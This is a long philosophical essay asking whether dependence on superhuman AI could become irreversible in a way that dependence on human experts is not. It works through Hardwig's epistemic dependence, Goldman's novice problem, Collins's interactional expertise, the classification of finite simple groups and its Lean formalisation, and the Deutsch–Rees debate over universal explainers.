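# Why dependence on superhuman AI may be harder to reverse than dependence on human experts

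## The claimed difference between an expert and a superhuman AI

Epistemic dependence means believing something, or acting on it, because a more knowledgeable party says so, without having the reasons oneself. Nearly everyone does this most of the time. For example, most patients who take metformin for diabetes have never read a trial of the drug and could not judge one; they take it because a doctor prescribed it. John Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), which began the current philosophical debate about trust in science, argued that this is not irrational, because a layperson can have good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons. The layperson's reasons concern the expert's training and record, and they add nothing to the evidence about the drug. But Hardwig thought that anyone who refused to believe things on this basis would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs.

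Suppose an AI, instead of the doctor, recommends a new drug to the same patient, and no living pharmacologist can follow its reasoning. The patient's position hardly changes, since the patient could not follow the doctor's reasoning either, but now nobody else can follow the AI's. Some people conclude that dependence on such an AI would be harder to end than dependence on the doctor, and might become impossible to end.

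Nobody fully understands metformin, so the difference between the two drugs is not simply that one is understood and the other is not. Millions of people have taken metformin over some 70 years without a complete account of how it works (Carter, 2026, *The Legibility Problem*). *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (Heidari and Mohseni, 2026) gives general anaesthesia and lithium as similar cases. But people do know how metformin reached the pharmacy. Carter traces its development from herbal medicine through chemical purification and animal studies to clinical trials. People carried out every stage, and others with the right training could do it again.

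So people can check that an answer is correct without understanding it. Understanding an answer means being able to explain why it is correct, criticise it and extend it to new problems. A clinical trial, for example, can show that patients who took a drug did better than patients who did not, without helping pharmacologists explain why. Heidari and Mohseni imagine an oracle that answers any question correctly but never gives a reason. They think people should use its answers. But in a world that relied on the oracle, nobody could explain why its vaccine works, or carry on if the oracle stopped answering. They want scientists to label such results "verified" and keep "understood" for results that people can explain, defend and contest.

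The last term is the capability gap, the difference between what two particular parties can do or know in a given field. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) treats *epistemic authority* as similarly relative. A party is an authority for some person, in some domain, at some time, whereas an expert has to pass a fixed threshold of knowledge. A family doctor is an authority on the heart for most patients but not for a cardiologist. A superhuman AI, meaning one that outperforms the best humans at a given task, is more capable than every human at that task.

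### Four tests of whether a dependence can end

A dependent party has four possible ways out, and each gives a question to ask about any particular case.

1. Can it check the work? The patient can ask a second doctor, and a health agency can run the trial again.
2. Can it learn the work? Medical school is slow and expensive, but it exists.
3. Can it find another supplier? There are other doctors and other manufacturers.
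4. Can it do without? The patient can stop taking the drug and put up with the consequences, which may be serious.

A dependence is one-way when the answer to all four questions is no. Some ways out are better than others. People who can check an answer don't have to take the supplier's word for it, but they still need the supplier for the next answer. Laypeople also tend to rely on other experts to check. In Hardwig's example, a patient who asks several local physicians about a cardiologist learns something useful, but only spreads the reliance over more people.

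The answers also depend on whether the dependent party is one person or a whole society. Hardwig described his own losing struggle with first-year calculus and doubted that any amount of time would have let him grasp the evidence for relativity. He may well have been unable to learn physics, but his society can, because it trains new physicists every year. The philosopher Boge, working with Paul Grünke, similarly distinguishes processes that a given person cannot fully know from processes that nobody can. The argument about AI concerns the dependence of humanity, or at least of a whole community, so one person's failure at calculus does not count against it.

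### The argument

With those terms in place the argument is short.

1. Human minds share one basic design, so another person with the right training can learn or check what any one expert knows.
2. People can therefore end their dependence on any expert, at the price of training someone.
3. A superhuman AI may know things that trained people cannot learn or check, or cannot learn or check fast enough.
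4. The AI's lead may keep growing.
5. Dependence on it may therefore become one-way.

The conclusion is only that this may happen, because steps 3 and 4 are uncertain. Showing that it will happen would require much stronger support for both steps.

Step 3 treats two different ways for humans to fall behind as if they were the same. A gap of kind is a gap that no amount of time, teaching or note-taking would let a human close. A dog can learn that its owner comes home at six, but no training will teach it why the owner seems an hour late on the Monday after the clocks go back. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vernor Vinge also used a dog to make the point, asking whether a thousand years of dog life, run at high speed, would produce any human insight. He called a mind that is merely faster than ours "weakly" superhuman and kept "strong superhumanity" for something that extra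 speed would not produce. Nick Bostrom made nearly the same distinction in *Superintelligence*. As the reading guide *Superintelligence 5* summarizes it, a speed superintelligence does what humans do but faster, while a quality superintelligence does intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do.

In a gap of pace, humans could master any one of an AI's results, but not as fast as new ones arrive. Suppose an AI produces ten results a day and a specialist needs a month to master one. A field with 200 specialists would master 200 results a month while 300 arrive, leaving a backlog of 12,000 after ten years. Training another 100 specialists would stop the backlog growing. But if the AI's output doubled every year, the field would need 300 specialists to keep up at the start, 600 a year later and more than 300,000 after ten years.

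Either gap could support the argument, but they rely on different steps. With a gap of kind, learning fails at once and for good, so it hardly matters whether the AI's lead grows. With a gap of pace, the argument depends mostly on the growth in step 4, because a community facing a steady flow of new knowledge can in principle hire enough people to keep up. Individuals have lived with a gap of pace for a long time. Hardwig thought that with enough talent he might escape reliance on any given expert, but never on experts altogether, since "intellect is too small and life too short". This is tolerable because other people have the knowledge he lacks. If only an AI has that knowledge, the whole community depends on the AI as Hardwig depended on experts.

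It is not always easy to tell a gap of kind from a gap of pace. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, uses a distinction from the philosopher Paul Humphreys. A process is opaque to people who do not know everything relevant about it. The opacity is accidental if they could learn the rest, and essential if their own nature rules that out. The case Humphreys had in mind looks like a gap of pace, although his definition of essential opacity suggests a gap of kind. He was thinking of computer simulations, whose steps are each simple but too many and too fast for any group of people to follow. Someone with unlimited time could work through them all, although in practice nobody will ever close the gap.

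### Formal proof and Lean

Several of the best-documented cases of AI surpassing human experts come from mathematics, where people can check an answer completely without understanding it. They can do this when the answer is a formal proof, which is written so that a computer can check every step. Mathematicians normally leave out whatever a trained reader can supply, but in a formal proof each step has to follow by a fixed rule from axioms, definitions or earlier steps. Lean is the most used language for writing such proofs. At its core is a program called the kernel, which accepts or rejects the finished proof. The tools that search for a proof can be arbitrarily complicated and unreliable because, as *Type Checking in Lean 4* explains, they only produce proofs for the kernel to check. People can therefore accept a proof written by an AI without trusting the AI.

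People who use Lean to check an AI's proof still have to trust a few other things. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what its statement means. Lean's kernel checks only the proof's validity. A person still has to read the formal statement, with all its definitions, and decide whether it expresses what mathematicians meant to ask. The document also groups unreviewed AI-written proofs with code that may be intended to mislead. For high-risk cases, it recommends that people write the statement themselves in a trusted environment, build the AI's proof in a sandbox where it can do no damage, and check the result with both the kernel and an independently developed checker.

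With those precautions, mathematics can pass the checking test while failing the learning test. This happened in November 2026 with an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Landymore (2026) describes the proof as almost unreadable. Most fields have nothing like the kernel. Drugs can be tested in clinical trials, but these are slower and give only a probability. Recommendations about economic policy may have no comparable check at all. The kernel also needs a question that people can state for themselves, and an AI whose knowledge differed from ours in kind might have answers to questions that nobody could write down.

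### Where people disagree

The premise about human minds is less secure than it looks. A writer on the academic blog Crooked Timber (2026) observes that people often cannot see into each other's minds, or fully into their own. The way modern research is done also casts doubt on the idea that one trained person can take over from another. Hardwig describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not have known how a given number in it was produced. Building the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps 50 more. Nobody could have learned or redone all of that alone. The premise holds only in the weaker form that each part of the work is within reach of some trained person and there are few enough parts to share out.

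Step 3 is the most disputed step. The physicist David Deutsch rejects the gap of kind because he holds that humans are universal explainers, able to understand anything that can be explained. If he is right, only the gap of pace is left to support the argument. Koskinen and Carter also differ on what people fail to understand. Koskinen is worried about the machine itself. Scientists who use an instrument they don't understand rely on the people who built it and do understand it, but for many AI systems there are no such people. Carter's worry is that people won't understand what the machine produces. This is a separate problem, since an AI whose inner workings are opaque may still write a proof that any graduate student can follow. The argument needs Carter's version, because the inner workings of human experts are opaque too.

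An older case falls between the human expert and the superhuman AI. When Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem in the 1970s, a computer checked more cases than any human could survey, and mathematicians argued over whether this was a proof. Heidari and Mohseni think the proof won acceptance partly because people had designed its strategy and could understand the program. An AI's proof may have no strategy that any human has grasped.

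Ortmann (2025) raises a different objection in *Of opaque oracles*, accepting that some AI systems are opaque but denying that this creates a new problem. Ortmann argues that scientists are entitled to rely on AlphaFold2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, so long as tests run by trustworthy researchers have established its reliability. Heidari and Mohseni answer that reliability may be enough for knowledge, but that science also aims at understanding. Both sides mostly discuss whether reliance is justified, which is a separate question from whether people could stop relying on the AI. Well-tested reliability might even make stopping harder by removing any reason to maintain an alternative.

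The classic argument that the lead will keep growing comes from I. J. Good, whom Vinge quotes. Good argued that a machine better than humans at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so each generation could build a stronger one and leave human intelligence far behind. Vinge thought this likely by 2030, but he also described a future in which hardware stops improving because people fail to automate its design, and only measurement can settle which is right.

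The five steps also leave out two ways to stop depending on a particular AI, which are switching to a rival company's AI and doing without AI. Switching would free people from one supplier but leave them as dependent on AI as before. Doing without AI depends on whether people have kept the skills, which they can lose even when no superhuman AI is involved. Heidari and Mohseni cite an experiment in which people who learned a new programming library with AI help were later worse at understanding concepts and fixing errors, and had not saved significant time. They argue that in the past, when most people gave up a task, specialists and teachers usually kept the knowledge of it. AI can take over a task without any human keeping that knowledge. A country that stopped training doctors could lose the ability to treat diabetes on its own while relying on an AI no better than its doctors had been.

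## Human experts: a sociologist among physicists and a 15,000-page proof

The argument for one-way dependence assumes that the capability gaps between humans are bounded. A physicist knows far more physics than a sociologist, but she learned it in a couple of decades, and someone else could too. This assumption is harder to defend where human expertise has gone about as far as it can, as with experiments too big for any one person, or a proof so long that perhaps four people understood it.

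### An experiment too big for one person

Hardwig got the details of his 99-author physics paper from one of its co-authors, William Bugg, a physicist at the University of Tennessee. The team fired a beam of high-energy light into a bubble chamber, a tank of liquid hydrogen in which charged particles leave visible tracks, and looked for short-lived particles containing a charm quark. Five groups in different places then divided up the data. They looked at more than two million pictures, measured 300,000 interesting events and ended up with 47 that counted. The West Coast group had 40 people and spent about 60 person-years on a third of the data. If the others worked at the same rate, the analysis took 180 person-years. Building the equipment and collecting the data took roughly another 100, for a total of 280, or seven working lives of forty years.

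Time was not the only obstacle to doing the work alone. All 99 authors were experimentalists, so none of them could have made the changes to theory that their result might require. Most theorists could not have run the experiment, and neither group could have built the equipment. Even the three-and-a-half-page article was drafted by some of the team and corrected by the others. Bugg also expected another team to find a much better technique within three years, so anyone who redid the work alone would have ended up with an obsolete result.

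Hardwig reduces the situation to a simple chain of inferences. One person has established *m* and another has established *n*. A third takes *m* on trust, knows that *m* implies *o*, and concludes *o*. A fourth takes *n* and *o* on trust, knows that together they imply *p*, and concludes *p*. Nobody has all the evidence for *p*, so either a person can know something "vicariously", without the evidence and perhaps without fully understanding it, or the group knows *p* and no individual does. Hardwig leaves the choice to his reader, though he suspects that most philosophers will find it easier to accept that the group knows *p*.

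Either way, the trust is reasonable for two reasons. Hardwig insists that a chain of appeals to authority has to end with someone who has the evidence, and in the physics team every link does. The physicists can also catch one another's errors. A layperson who suspects an expert of bias has little to go on except the suspicion, but suspected bias matters less among colleagues, because they can test the argument itself. The theorist also needs the engineer as much as the engineer needs the theorist, so no one on the team is at the mercy of someone who needs nothing in return.

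### How a novice can choose between experts

Hardwig was more pessimistic about the layperson outside the team. He thought a layperson would generally have to know what doctors know to find out whether a doctor is competent. When the best experts disagree, he thought, the layperson must either suspend belief or choose on grounds that are not really rational.

The philosopher Alvin Goldman thought this too pessimistic. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) he imagined a novice facing two experts who contradict each other, and listed five kinds of evidence the novice could use:

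1. the arguments each expert gives for one view and against the other;
2. whether further experts side with one of them;
3. what people who can judge expertise think of the two, including the degrees and posts that institutions have given them;
4. the interests and biases of each;
5. their past records.

Each of these has problems. Goldman calls a statement esoteric if the novice can't judge it and exoteric if the novice can. Experts' arguments are full of esoteric statements, so the novice often has to go by how well each expert answers the other's objections, which may only show who is the better debater.

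Agreement among experts adds evidence for a claim only if their judgments are to some degree independent. Suppose an expert answers yes-or-no questions correctly four times in five. If a claim starts at even odds, that expert's endorsement raises the odds that it is true to 4 to 1, and the agreement of a second, independent expert of the same quality raises them to 16 to 1. But a disciple who repeats whatever the first expert believes would have agreed whether the claim was true or false, so adding any number of such disciples leaves the odds unchanged.

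Track records look like the most promising way for a novice to judge experts, because anyone can eventually check some claims that only experts can assess at first. Only an astronomer can work out that there will be an eclipse over a particular town on a particular day a century from now, but on that day anybody in the town can see whether it happens. A novice who has seen enough predictions come true has grounds to trust an expert without understanding any astronomy. Goldman's overall verdict was mixed, since in many fields nobody collects such a record and in some the outcomes never become clear to outsiders.

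Most of this evidence gets weaker when the expert is an AI that outperforms everybody. No human is then a better judge of the AI's expertise, and agreement from other AI systems counts for less if their makers trained them on much the same material. The AI's track record is still useful evidence, and the usual case for deferring to AI is based on it. *Epistemic Deference to AI* describes the argument that if an authority reliably outperforms you, mixing your own judgment into its verdict can only lower your accuracy. One drawback, according to the same article, is that an AI may give a wrong answer in exactly the same way as a right one, whereas human experts hesitate, contradict themselves or break the known rules of their field, and a layperson can notice this.

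### A sociologist passes as a physicist

Goldman's novice stays a novice, but Harry Collins, a sociologist at Cardiff University, tried to find out how far an outsider can get into a field without practising it. He had spent more than thirty years following the physicists who search for gravitational waves, faint ripples in space produced by violent astronomical events. He interviewed them, went to their meetings and talked physics with them, but he did not do physics himself.

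In 2006, Collins and his colleagues reported the test, a variant of Alan Turing's imitation game. A gravitational-wave physicist wrote seven technical questions, which Collins and a different gravitational-wave physicist answered in writing. One question asked whether a laser interferometer, the L-shaped instrument physicists use to look for gravitational waves, could measure a wave that would make a ring of particles swell and shrink while staying circular. The team sent both sets of answers to nine researchers in the field and asked them to identify the physicist's. Seven could not tell, and the other two chose Collins.

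So no judge got it right, which is striking, but the test involved only one sociologist and seven questions. A judge who says "I can't tell" after reading seven short answers might have been able to tell after an hour's conversation. The group's other experiments help to show that the game isn't simply too easy. Colour-blind people, who have heard others talk about colour all their lives, mostly managed to pass as people with normal colour vision. People without perfect pitch mostly failed to pass as people who have it, presumably because they had never lived among people who talk about having it.

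Collins calls what he had acquired *interactional expertise*, the ability to speak the language of a specialism fluently without being able to practise it. *Contributory expertise* is the ability to do the work. Collins could discuss a detector's sources of noise, but he could not do the mathematics expected of a working physicist, design or run a detector, or write a paper that advanced the field. Under the definition of understanding used here, he could explain much of the field and criticise some of it, but he could not extend it.

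Collins's experience supports the premise about bounded gaps, because it seems that a person without a physicist's training can learn enough to ask physicists good questions and follow the answers, which makes experts answerable to more people than their fellow experts. But it took Collins decades, and he needed a community of physicists who patiently corrected his mistakes. Few laypeople will ever put that much time and effort into one field, and nobody could do so for all the fields they rely on.

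### The classification of finite simple groups

In mathematics, a group is a collection of transformations that can be combined and undone, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking unchanged. Every finite group breaks down into simple groups, somewhat as every whole number breaks down into primes. According to the classification theorem, every finite simple group is either a cyclic group of prime order (such as the rotations of a regular polygon with a prime number of sides), an alternating group (the reorderings of five or more objects that use an even number of swaps), a member of one of sixteen infinite families "of Lie type", or one of 26 exceptions called sporadic groups.

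The classification of finite simple groups can be stated in a sentence, but its proof takes between 10,000 and 15,000 pages because it has to show that no group is missing from the list. Mathematicians supposed that some finite simple group was not on the list, took the smallest such group, and ruled out every form it could have. More than 100 mathematicians wrote the proof in about 500 articles, most of them between 1950 and the early 1980s. In *Big mathematics*, a history of the project, Remmert and Waldecker describe how Daniel Gorenstein laid out a plan in 1972 that split the remaining work into cases, so that a young mathematician could work on one case without mastering the rest. They doubt that a proof like this can exist without at least one person who has the whole picture in mind. Gorenstein was that person from the 1970s until his death in 1992.

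Gorenstein announced in 1981 that the proof of the classification of finite simple groups was complete, and his colleagues largely took his word for it. But one large case, the "quasithin" groups, rested on unpublished work that turned out to be incomplete. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith took seven years and some 1,200 pages to close the gap. The Klein Project's *The Enormous Theorem* quotes Aschbacher as saying in 2004, 23 years after Gorenstein's announcement, that as far as he knew the last gap was closed, and that "for the moment" mathematicians could regard the classification as a theorem.

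By then the larger worry was that the people who understood the proof were getting old. When Scientific American (2015) reported on the project, Aschbacher, Smith, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon were between 66 and 71, and according to the magazine they might be the only people alive who understood the proof. Solomon, who had worked on it for his entire career, said, "I don't know that anyone has read everything." Smith said, "We could die, or we could retire, or we could forget." Later mathematicians would then have had to trust the theorem blindly or prove it again, and proving it again would have been close to impossible, according to the magazine.

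I think people were capable of understanding the proof, but too few wanted to learn it. According to Ronan's *The Classification*, the arguments were so technical that following them took years of study. That is a long time but well within a career. A reader who could master ten pages every working day would get through 15,000 pages in six years. Younger mathematicians, however, saw the theorem as finished and preferred open problems. One who did join, Inna Capdeboscq, got into the subject by taking a class from Solomon.

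Gorenstein, Lyons and Solomon had started to deal with this in the 1980s by rewriting the whole proof in one place. Thomas (2015), in *Rewriting the enormous theorem*, reports that they expected the new version to fill about ten volumes and 6,000 to 7,000 pages, with some parts of the argument improved. Six volumes had appeared by 2005, and by 2015 they were finishing the seventh.

The classification narrowly passes the four tests for ending a dependence. People could check it, but only in pieces, and they could learn it, given years and a teacher. There were other suppliers, but perhaps only three. Doing without it would have meant giving up every later result that relies on it. The gap between these four mathematicians and everyone else stayed limited largely because a few of them spent decades writing textbooks.

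### The computer-checked version

Until 2026 nobody had come close to checking the proof by computer. The best-known attempt covered only one part of it, the 1963 theorem of Walter Feit and John Thompson that every non-cyclic finite simple group has an even number of elements. Han (2026), in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*, notes that 15 people took six years to formalise the proof of that theorem. The article, from early September 2026, reports that an AI-assisted project led from Tsinghua University had formalised this theorem and three others in about seven months, but that a formal version of the whole proof was still a very long way off.

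The next month, on 26 October, Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) announced that the company's engineers and mathematicians, directing dozens of AI agents at a time, had written the whole classification in Lean in 24 days. A person reading one line a second for eight hours every working day would need about six years to finish its 43.1 million lines, roughly as long as the original proof would take at ten pages a day. Lean's kernel has checked all of it, so people need to read only the formal statement of the theorem, though even that is not trivial. Remmert and Waldecker quote Aschbacher's remark that merely defining many of the groups on the list takes some effort and sophistication.

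The translation also checked work that mathematicians had trusted for four decades. Most of the mistakes that Axiom found in the published papers were minor, such as misprints, errors in tables and missing hypotheses. It counted 34 departures from the published record as more noteworthy. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which the classification depends on.

*The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) defines what it means for a finite group to be unbalanced, and the theorem determines which groups can be. For a finite group *G*, let *O*(*G*) be its largest normal subgroup with an odd number of elements. A normal subgroup is one that mathematicians can factor out of *G* to leave a smaller group. An involution is an element *t* that undoes itself, as a half-turn does. The centralizer of *t* consists of the elements that commute with *t*, meaning that the two can be applied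 in either order with the same result. *G* is unbalanced if, for some involution *t*, the centralizer's largest normal subgroup with an odd number of elements is not contained in *O*(*G*).

The standard proof, from 1986, relies on a false assertion. Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026) gives the counterexample as PSL₂(49), a group with 58,800 elements, which is tiny for this subject. The theorem and the classification are both true nonetheless. Axiom, working with Lyons and Solomon, repaired the argument by another route, building on theory that Solomon published in 1976. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, otherwise follows the original human proof.

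The formal version removes one of the fears of 2015, that the theorem could become doubtful once the people who vouched for it had died. It does less about the other fear, because a student won't learn why the classification is true from a file of 43 million lines and still needs the rewritten volumes or somebody like Solomon.

### The objection that dependence is normal

Physicists sign papers containing numbers they could not derive, and for decades mathematicians built on a theorem whose proof almost none of them had read. These examples give some support to people who see relying on AI as a continuation of the trust science has always depended on.

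Heidari and Mohseni reply to this objection that trust in a human expert is acceptable because someone in the community still has the understanding, and others can question, contradict and hold that person to account. When no human understands an AI's output, the community lacks that understanding. They add that current AI systems do not answer for their claims as scientists do, because the systems have no reputation at stake and a profession cannot discipline them, although it can hold their developers to account. *Can AI become an Expert?* (Kim, 2024) similarly argues that an AI cannot be a trustee, pass on knowledge successfully or take responsibility.

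For many individuals the reply makes little practical difference. Being able to question an expert does little for someone like Hardwig, who could not master calculus, if he could not follow the answers. He is protected because other people can question the expert and have no reason to go easy on them. The reply is therefore about communities, and it does not depend on whether every human mind could in principle understand everything.

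Even a community that can question its experts may not catch their errors. Mathematicians could have questioned the quasithin case in 1981 and the Unbalanced Group Theorem at any time after 1986. They did not fix the first until 2004, and the false assertion in the second survived until a company's AI agents had to write out every step. Hardly anyone rereads an old proof that everyone already accepts. The classification is therefore poor evidence that human understanding is valuable because it catches errors.

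Human understanding was more useful for repair. Once the errors came to light, some people knew what the broken arguments were for and what could replace them. Aschbacher and Smith could close the quasithin gap because they knew the surrounding theory, and in 2026 Axiom could go to Lyons and Solomon. This fits one reason Heidari and Mohseni give for valuing understanding, that it lets a community diagnose and correct failures, including failures of the systems it relies on. It also explains why they see AI as different from earlier tools. A calculator took over one step and left people to judge the result, but an AI can take over the whole cycle, including the criticism.

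People can question an AI too, and an AI does not retire or forget. Lange complains in *Epistemic Deference to AI* that many systems return a verdict without reasons, which is true of a program that classifies X-rays but much less true of one that writes out a proof. Heidari and Mohseni can accept this objection, because their reply concerns only output that no human understands. If an AI explains its result until some specialists can defend it without help, the community again depends on people who understand the result. The same problem can arise with a human result. If Solomon and his colleagues had died before anyone learned the classification from them, people would have been using a theorem that nobody understood, although the papers would still have been there for anyone willing to spend six years reading.

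## Chimpanzees and quantum theory: is anything explainable beyond us?

Many mathematicians could have learned the classification of finite simple groups but chose to do something else, whereas a chimpanzee can't choose to learn mathematics. The astrophysicist Martin Rees, a former president of the Royal Society, has suggested that humans may be in the same position as chimpanzees without knowing it. Just as a chimpanzee can't understand quantum theory, there may be parts of reality that human brains can't take in. Rees (2014) gave the same warning in *We'll Never Hit Barriers To Scientific Understanding*, whose title is the belief he wants scientists to drop, although he thought most fields had a long way to go before the human intellect would "hit the buffers".

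If Rees is right, some minds could differ from human minds in kind, and an AI might have one of them. His comparison is persuasive because nobody is surprised that chimpanzees, though intelligent and closely related to us, could never be taught quantum theory. It would be a strange piece of luck if our species, so close to theirs, could understand everything. David Deutsch thinks that humans do have roughly this ability, and that luck had little to do with it.

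### Deutsch's argument from universal computers

Deutsch quotes Rees's comparison in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) and replies, "But that cannot be so." His argument begins with the history of computers. Early calculating machines had narrow uses. Colossus, which British codebreakers used in the Second World War, was nearly a general-purpose computer but was used only to break codes. American engineers built ENIAC to calculate artillery tables, and after the war people also used it to forecast the weather and work on the hydrogen bomb. Deutsch calls this a jump to universality, in which a small improvement takes a machine from a limited range of tasks to all the tasks that any computer can do.

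In 1936 Alan Turing imagined a machine that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one at a time, following a fixed table of rules. He showed that one such machine, the universal machine, can do the work of any other if its tape carries a description of the other machine. Computers have since become far faster and gained far more memory, but none yet built can compute a function that the universal machine could not eventually compute.

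Deutsch gets from there to human understanding in four steps.

1. Some program on a universal computer can imitate anything a physical object does, as finely as one likes, given enough time and memory. Deutsch makes this claim in an essay for the Oxford Martin School. Brains and AIs are both physical objects.
2. A human brain is a universal computer, so it can run any program an AI can run, apart from limits of speed and memory.
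3. Technology can remove those limits. People already think with pencil, paper and computers, and if somebody builds hardware that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same hardware to speed up their own thinking.
4. Humans are also universal explainers, so they can come to understand anything that can be explained.

It follows that an AI can lead humans only in speed, memory and whatever it has already learned. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch (2019) called it a fallacy to worry that AIs might one day be to humans what humans are to insects. He was writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a program that thinks in the full sense that people do. In *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, recorded by Joseph Walker, Deutsch argued more briefly that no AGI could exceed the abilities of a universal Turing machine, which limits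 what any AGI can be.

The first three steps prove less than they seem to. In the same conversation, Deutsch remarked that the chip in his washing machine is a universal computer, yet nobody expects it to understand quantum theory. He has also said that apes could probably run a human mind if their neurons were suitably changed, even though they have much less memory. So on his own account, the chimpanzee lacks the right software. Deutsch's case against Rees therefore depends on the fourth step, because an argument about hardware can't show that humans have all the software they need.

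Deutsch defends that step in two ways. First, he follows the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that people create all knowledge by guessing at explanations and then criticising the guesses. Deutsch infers that every thinking thing, biological or artificial, must create knowledge in fundamentally the same way. Since guessing and criticising are not tied to any subject, a mind that can do them at all can presumably do them about anything. Second, he argues that a realm only superhumans could explain would be no better than a supernatural one, and that anyone willing to believe in it might as well have kept the Greek myth of Persephone as an explanation of the seasons.

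Comparing Rees's claim to a myth doesn't work very well. The Persephone myth is a bad explanation of winter because a storyteller could swap in another goddess and explain winter equally well. Rees is predicting that inquiry will stall somewhere, not offering an explanation. Quantum theory isn't supernatural just because chimpanzees can't understand it, and the same would be true of a theory that humans couldn't understand.

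Deutsch's better reply is that chimpanzees don't explain things at all. If a creature either can explain things or can't, then humans did not overtake chimpanzees by explaining better, and nothing could overtake humans that way. Dwarkesh Patel, in the podcast episode *David Deutsch*, challenged this with a cat that climbs onto a countertop and jumps at a door handle to open the door. The cat seems to have had a theory and tested it. If cats have a little creativity, humans might have more and still not have all of it. Deutsch answered that the cat's genes supply a very sophisticated program for coping with unfamiliar places, like the one that lets a wolf chase a rabbit through trees it has never seen. Another wolf with that program would do the same thing in the same circumstances, whereas people around a campfire make up new stories about wolves.

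That may be the right account of cats, but it doesn't show that nothing lies above humans. Deutsch is fairly open about this in the book, where he calls it his "guess" that any true AI would be a general-purpose explainer and only "tentatively" assumes that abilities such as consciousness and explanation come together.

Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?* sides with Rees, arguing that natural selection shaped humans to reproduce, not to understand black holes. That premise is true but doesn't settle much, because natural selection didn't shape humans to understand calculus either. Deutsch thinks human brains evolved to copy complicated behaviour, such as making clothes and fires, which requires guessing what the other person is trying to do. In his account, people used this ability for hundreds of thousands of years almost entirely to keep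 their traditions unchanged, but it later turned out to work on physics as well.

### Finite memory and short lives

*The Beginning of Infinity* has drawn many objections because Turing's machine has an endless tape, while people have finite brains and die. In the forum thread *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI*, one commenter argues that limited memory also limits which theories a person can entertain, so a difference in quantity becomes a difference in quality. Another answers that people can make more memory whenever they need it. Deutsch says something similar about his laptop, which has finite memory and will eventually break but behaves exactly like a universal machine for everything he uses it for.

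More memory solves the storage problem, but a reader still has to take in what the notebook contains. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for ten hours a day gets through about 3.3 billion words in 60 years. If an argument were longer than that and nobody could shorten it, it could sit in a library without any one person having followed it from beginning to end. Deutsch likes a remark he attributes to Einstein, "My pencil and I are more clever than I." But another commenter in the thread points out that the pencil helped Einstein because the important results ended up back in his head, where he could reason with them.

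Differences that are "only" of speed and memory can also be enormous. In quantum computing, Deutsch's own field, an ordinary computer has to store about 2³⁰⁰ numbers to describe an arbitrary state of 300 quantum bits exactly. That is roughly 2 × 10⁹⁰ numbers, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. A quantum computer would need 300 good quantum bits. The two machines can compute the same functions in principle, but no ordinary computer will ever do this job. People can build the quantum computer and read off the answers, but then they are relying on it much as a patient relies on a doctor.

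Deutsch's full answer is that people could add the faster hardware to their own thinking, though Patel doubted that this would be easy. Nobody can yet do it anywhere near the scale the argument needs. A commenter in the thread grants that a version of himself with a slowly enlarged brain could come to understand anything. But he denies that this future self could explain everything to him as he is now, just as he could not explain to himself in kindergarten how group theory bears on semiconductors. The child could have learned each logical operation without knowing what it was for. So even if Deutsch is right about enlarged brains, people without them might be unable to understand some explanations, and those who wanted one would first have to get it from whoever makes the hardware.

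### Running a program and understanding it

Even if a brain can run every program an AI can run, it may not understand what it is running. The philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that running a program is not enough for understanding. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and by following the rules he passes out answers that convince them he speaks the language. He runs the program without understanding Chinese.

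A person can also understand a function perfectly well without being able to calculate many of its values. One of the commenters gives the example of the Ackermann function, which has a three-line definition that a student can learn in an afternoon. Its values grow so fast that A(4,2) has 19,729 digits, and nobody will ever write out A(5,5). Someone with unlimited time, paper and patience could calculate A(5,5) without understanding anything about it.

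Another commenter says this misreads Deutsch, who would hardly need the idea of a universal explainer if he thought a universal computer already understood everything. I think that reading of Deutsch is fair, but it leaves him with a weaker argument. Turing proved his result, but nobody has defined "explanation" precisely enough to prove that one kind of mind can produce every explanation, so the fourth step is a conjecture.

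Evidence can't give it much support either. People have explained a great deal since the 17th century, but they would have done so whether or not they can explain everything. We could learn which is true only from their failures, and when people fail to solve a problem, we can't tell whether they never could or just haven't yet.

### Adults who could not read an expiry date

If humans are universal explainers, then presumably all of them are. Patel asked Deutsch about the National Adult Literacy Survey, in which 21 to 24 percent of American adults scored at the lowest level. Patel said these people couldn't find the expiry date on a driver's licence or add up a bank deposit slip, and asked whether the theory of universal explainers fails if they can't explain quantum computing.

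Deutsch replied that some people do have brain damage that prevents them from learning such things, but far fewer than a quarter of the population. The rest have the hardware but lack the knowledge and the desire to do the work of acquiring it. He compared them to the writer Brett Hall, who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn it. Some of Deutsch's relatives had to migrate and quickly learned languages they had never wanted to speak. Learning quantum computing might take more work than learning a language, since someone who thinks mostly in terms of pride and fear would first have to learn a whole culture of logic and criticism.

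The survey is weaker evidence than Patel made it sound. Its 1993 report, *Adult Literacy in America*, says that many people at the lowest level could total a deposit slip, and that a quarter of the group were immigrants who may still have been learning English.

Patel had a stronger point about twins. Identical twins raised in different families have very similar IQ scores, with a correlation of about 0.8, which suggests that the differences between people don't come only from what they chose to learn. Deutsch suggested that some unnoticed trait might lead different parents to treat the twins alike. Patel answered that researchers would have to miss this trait even though it reliably affected parents in different homes, which seems unlikely.

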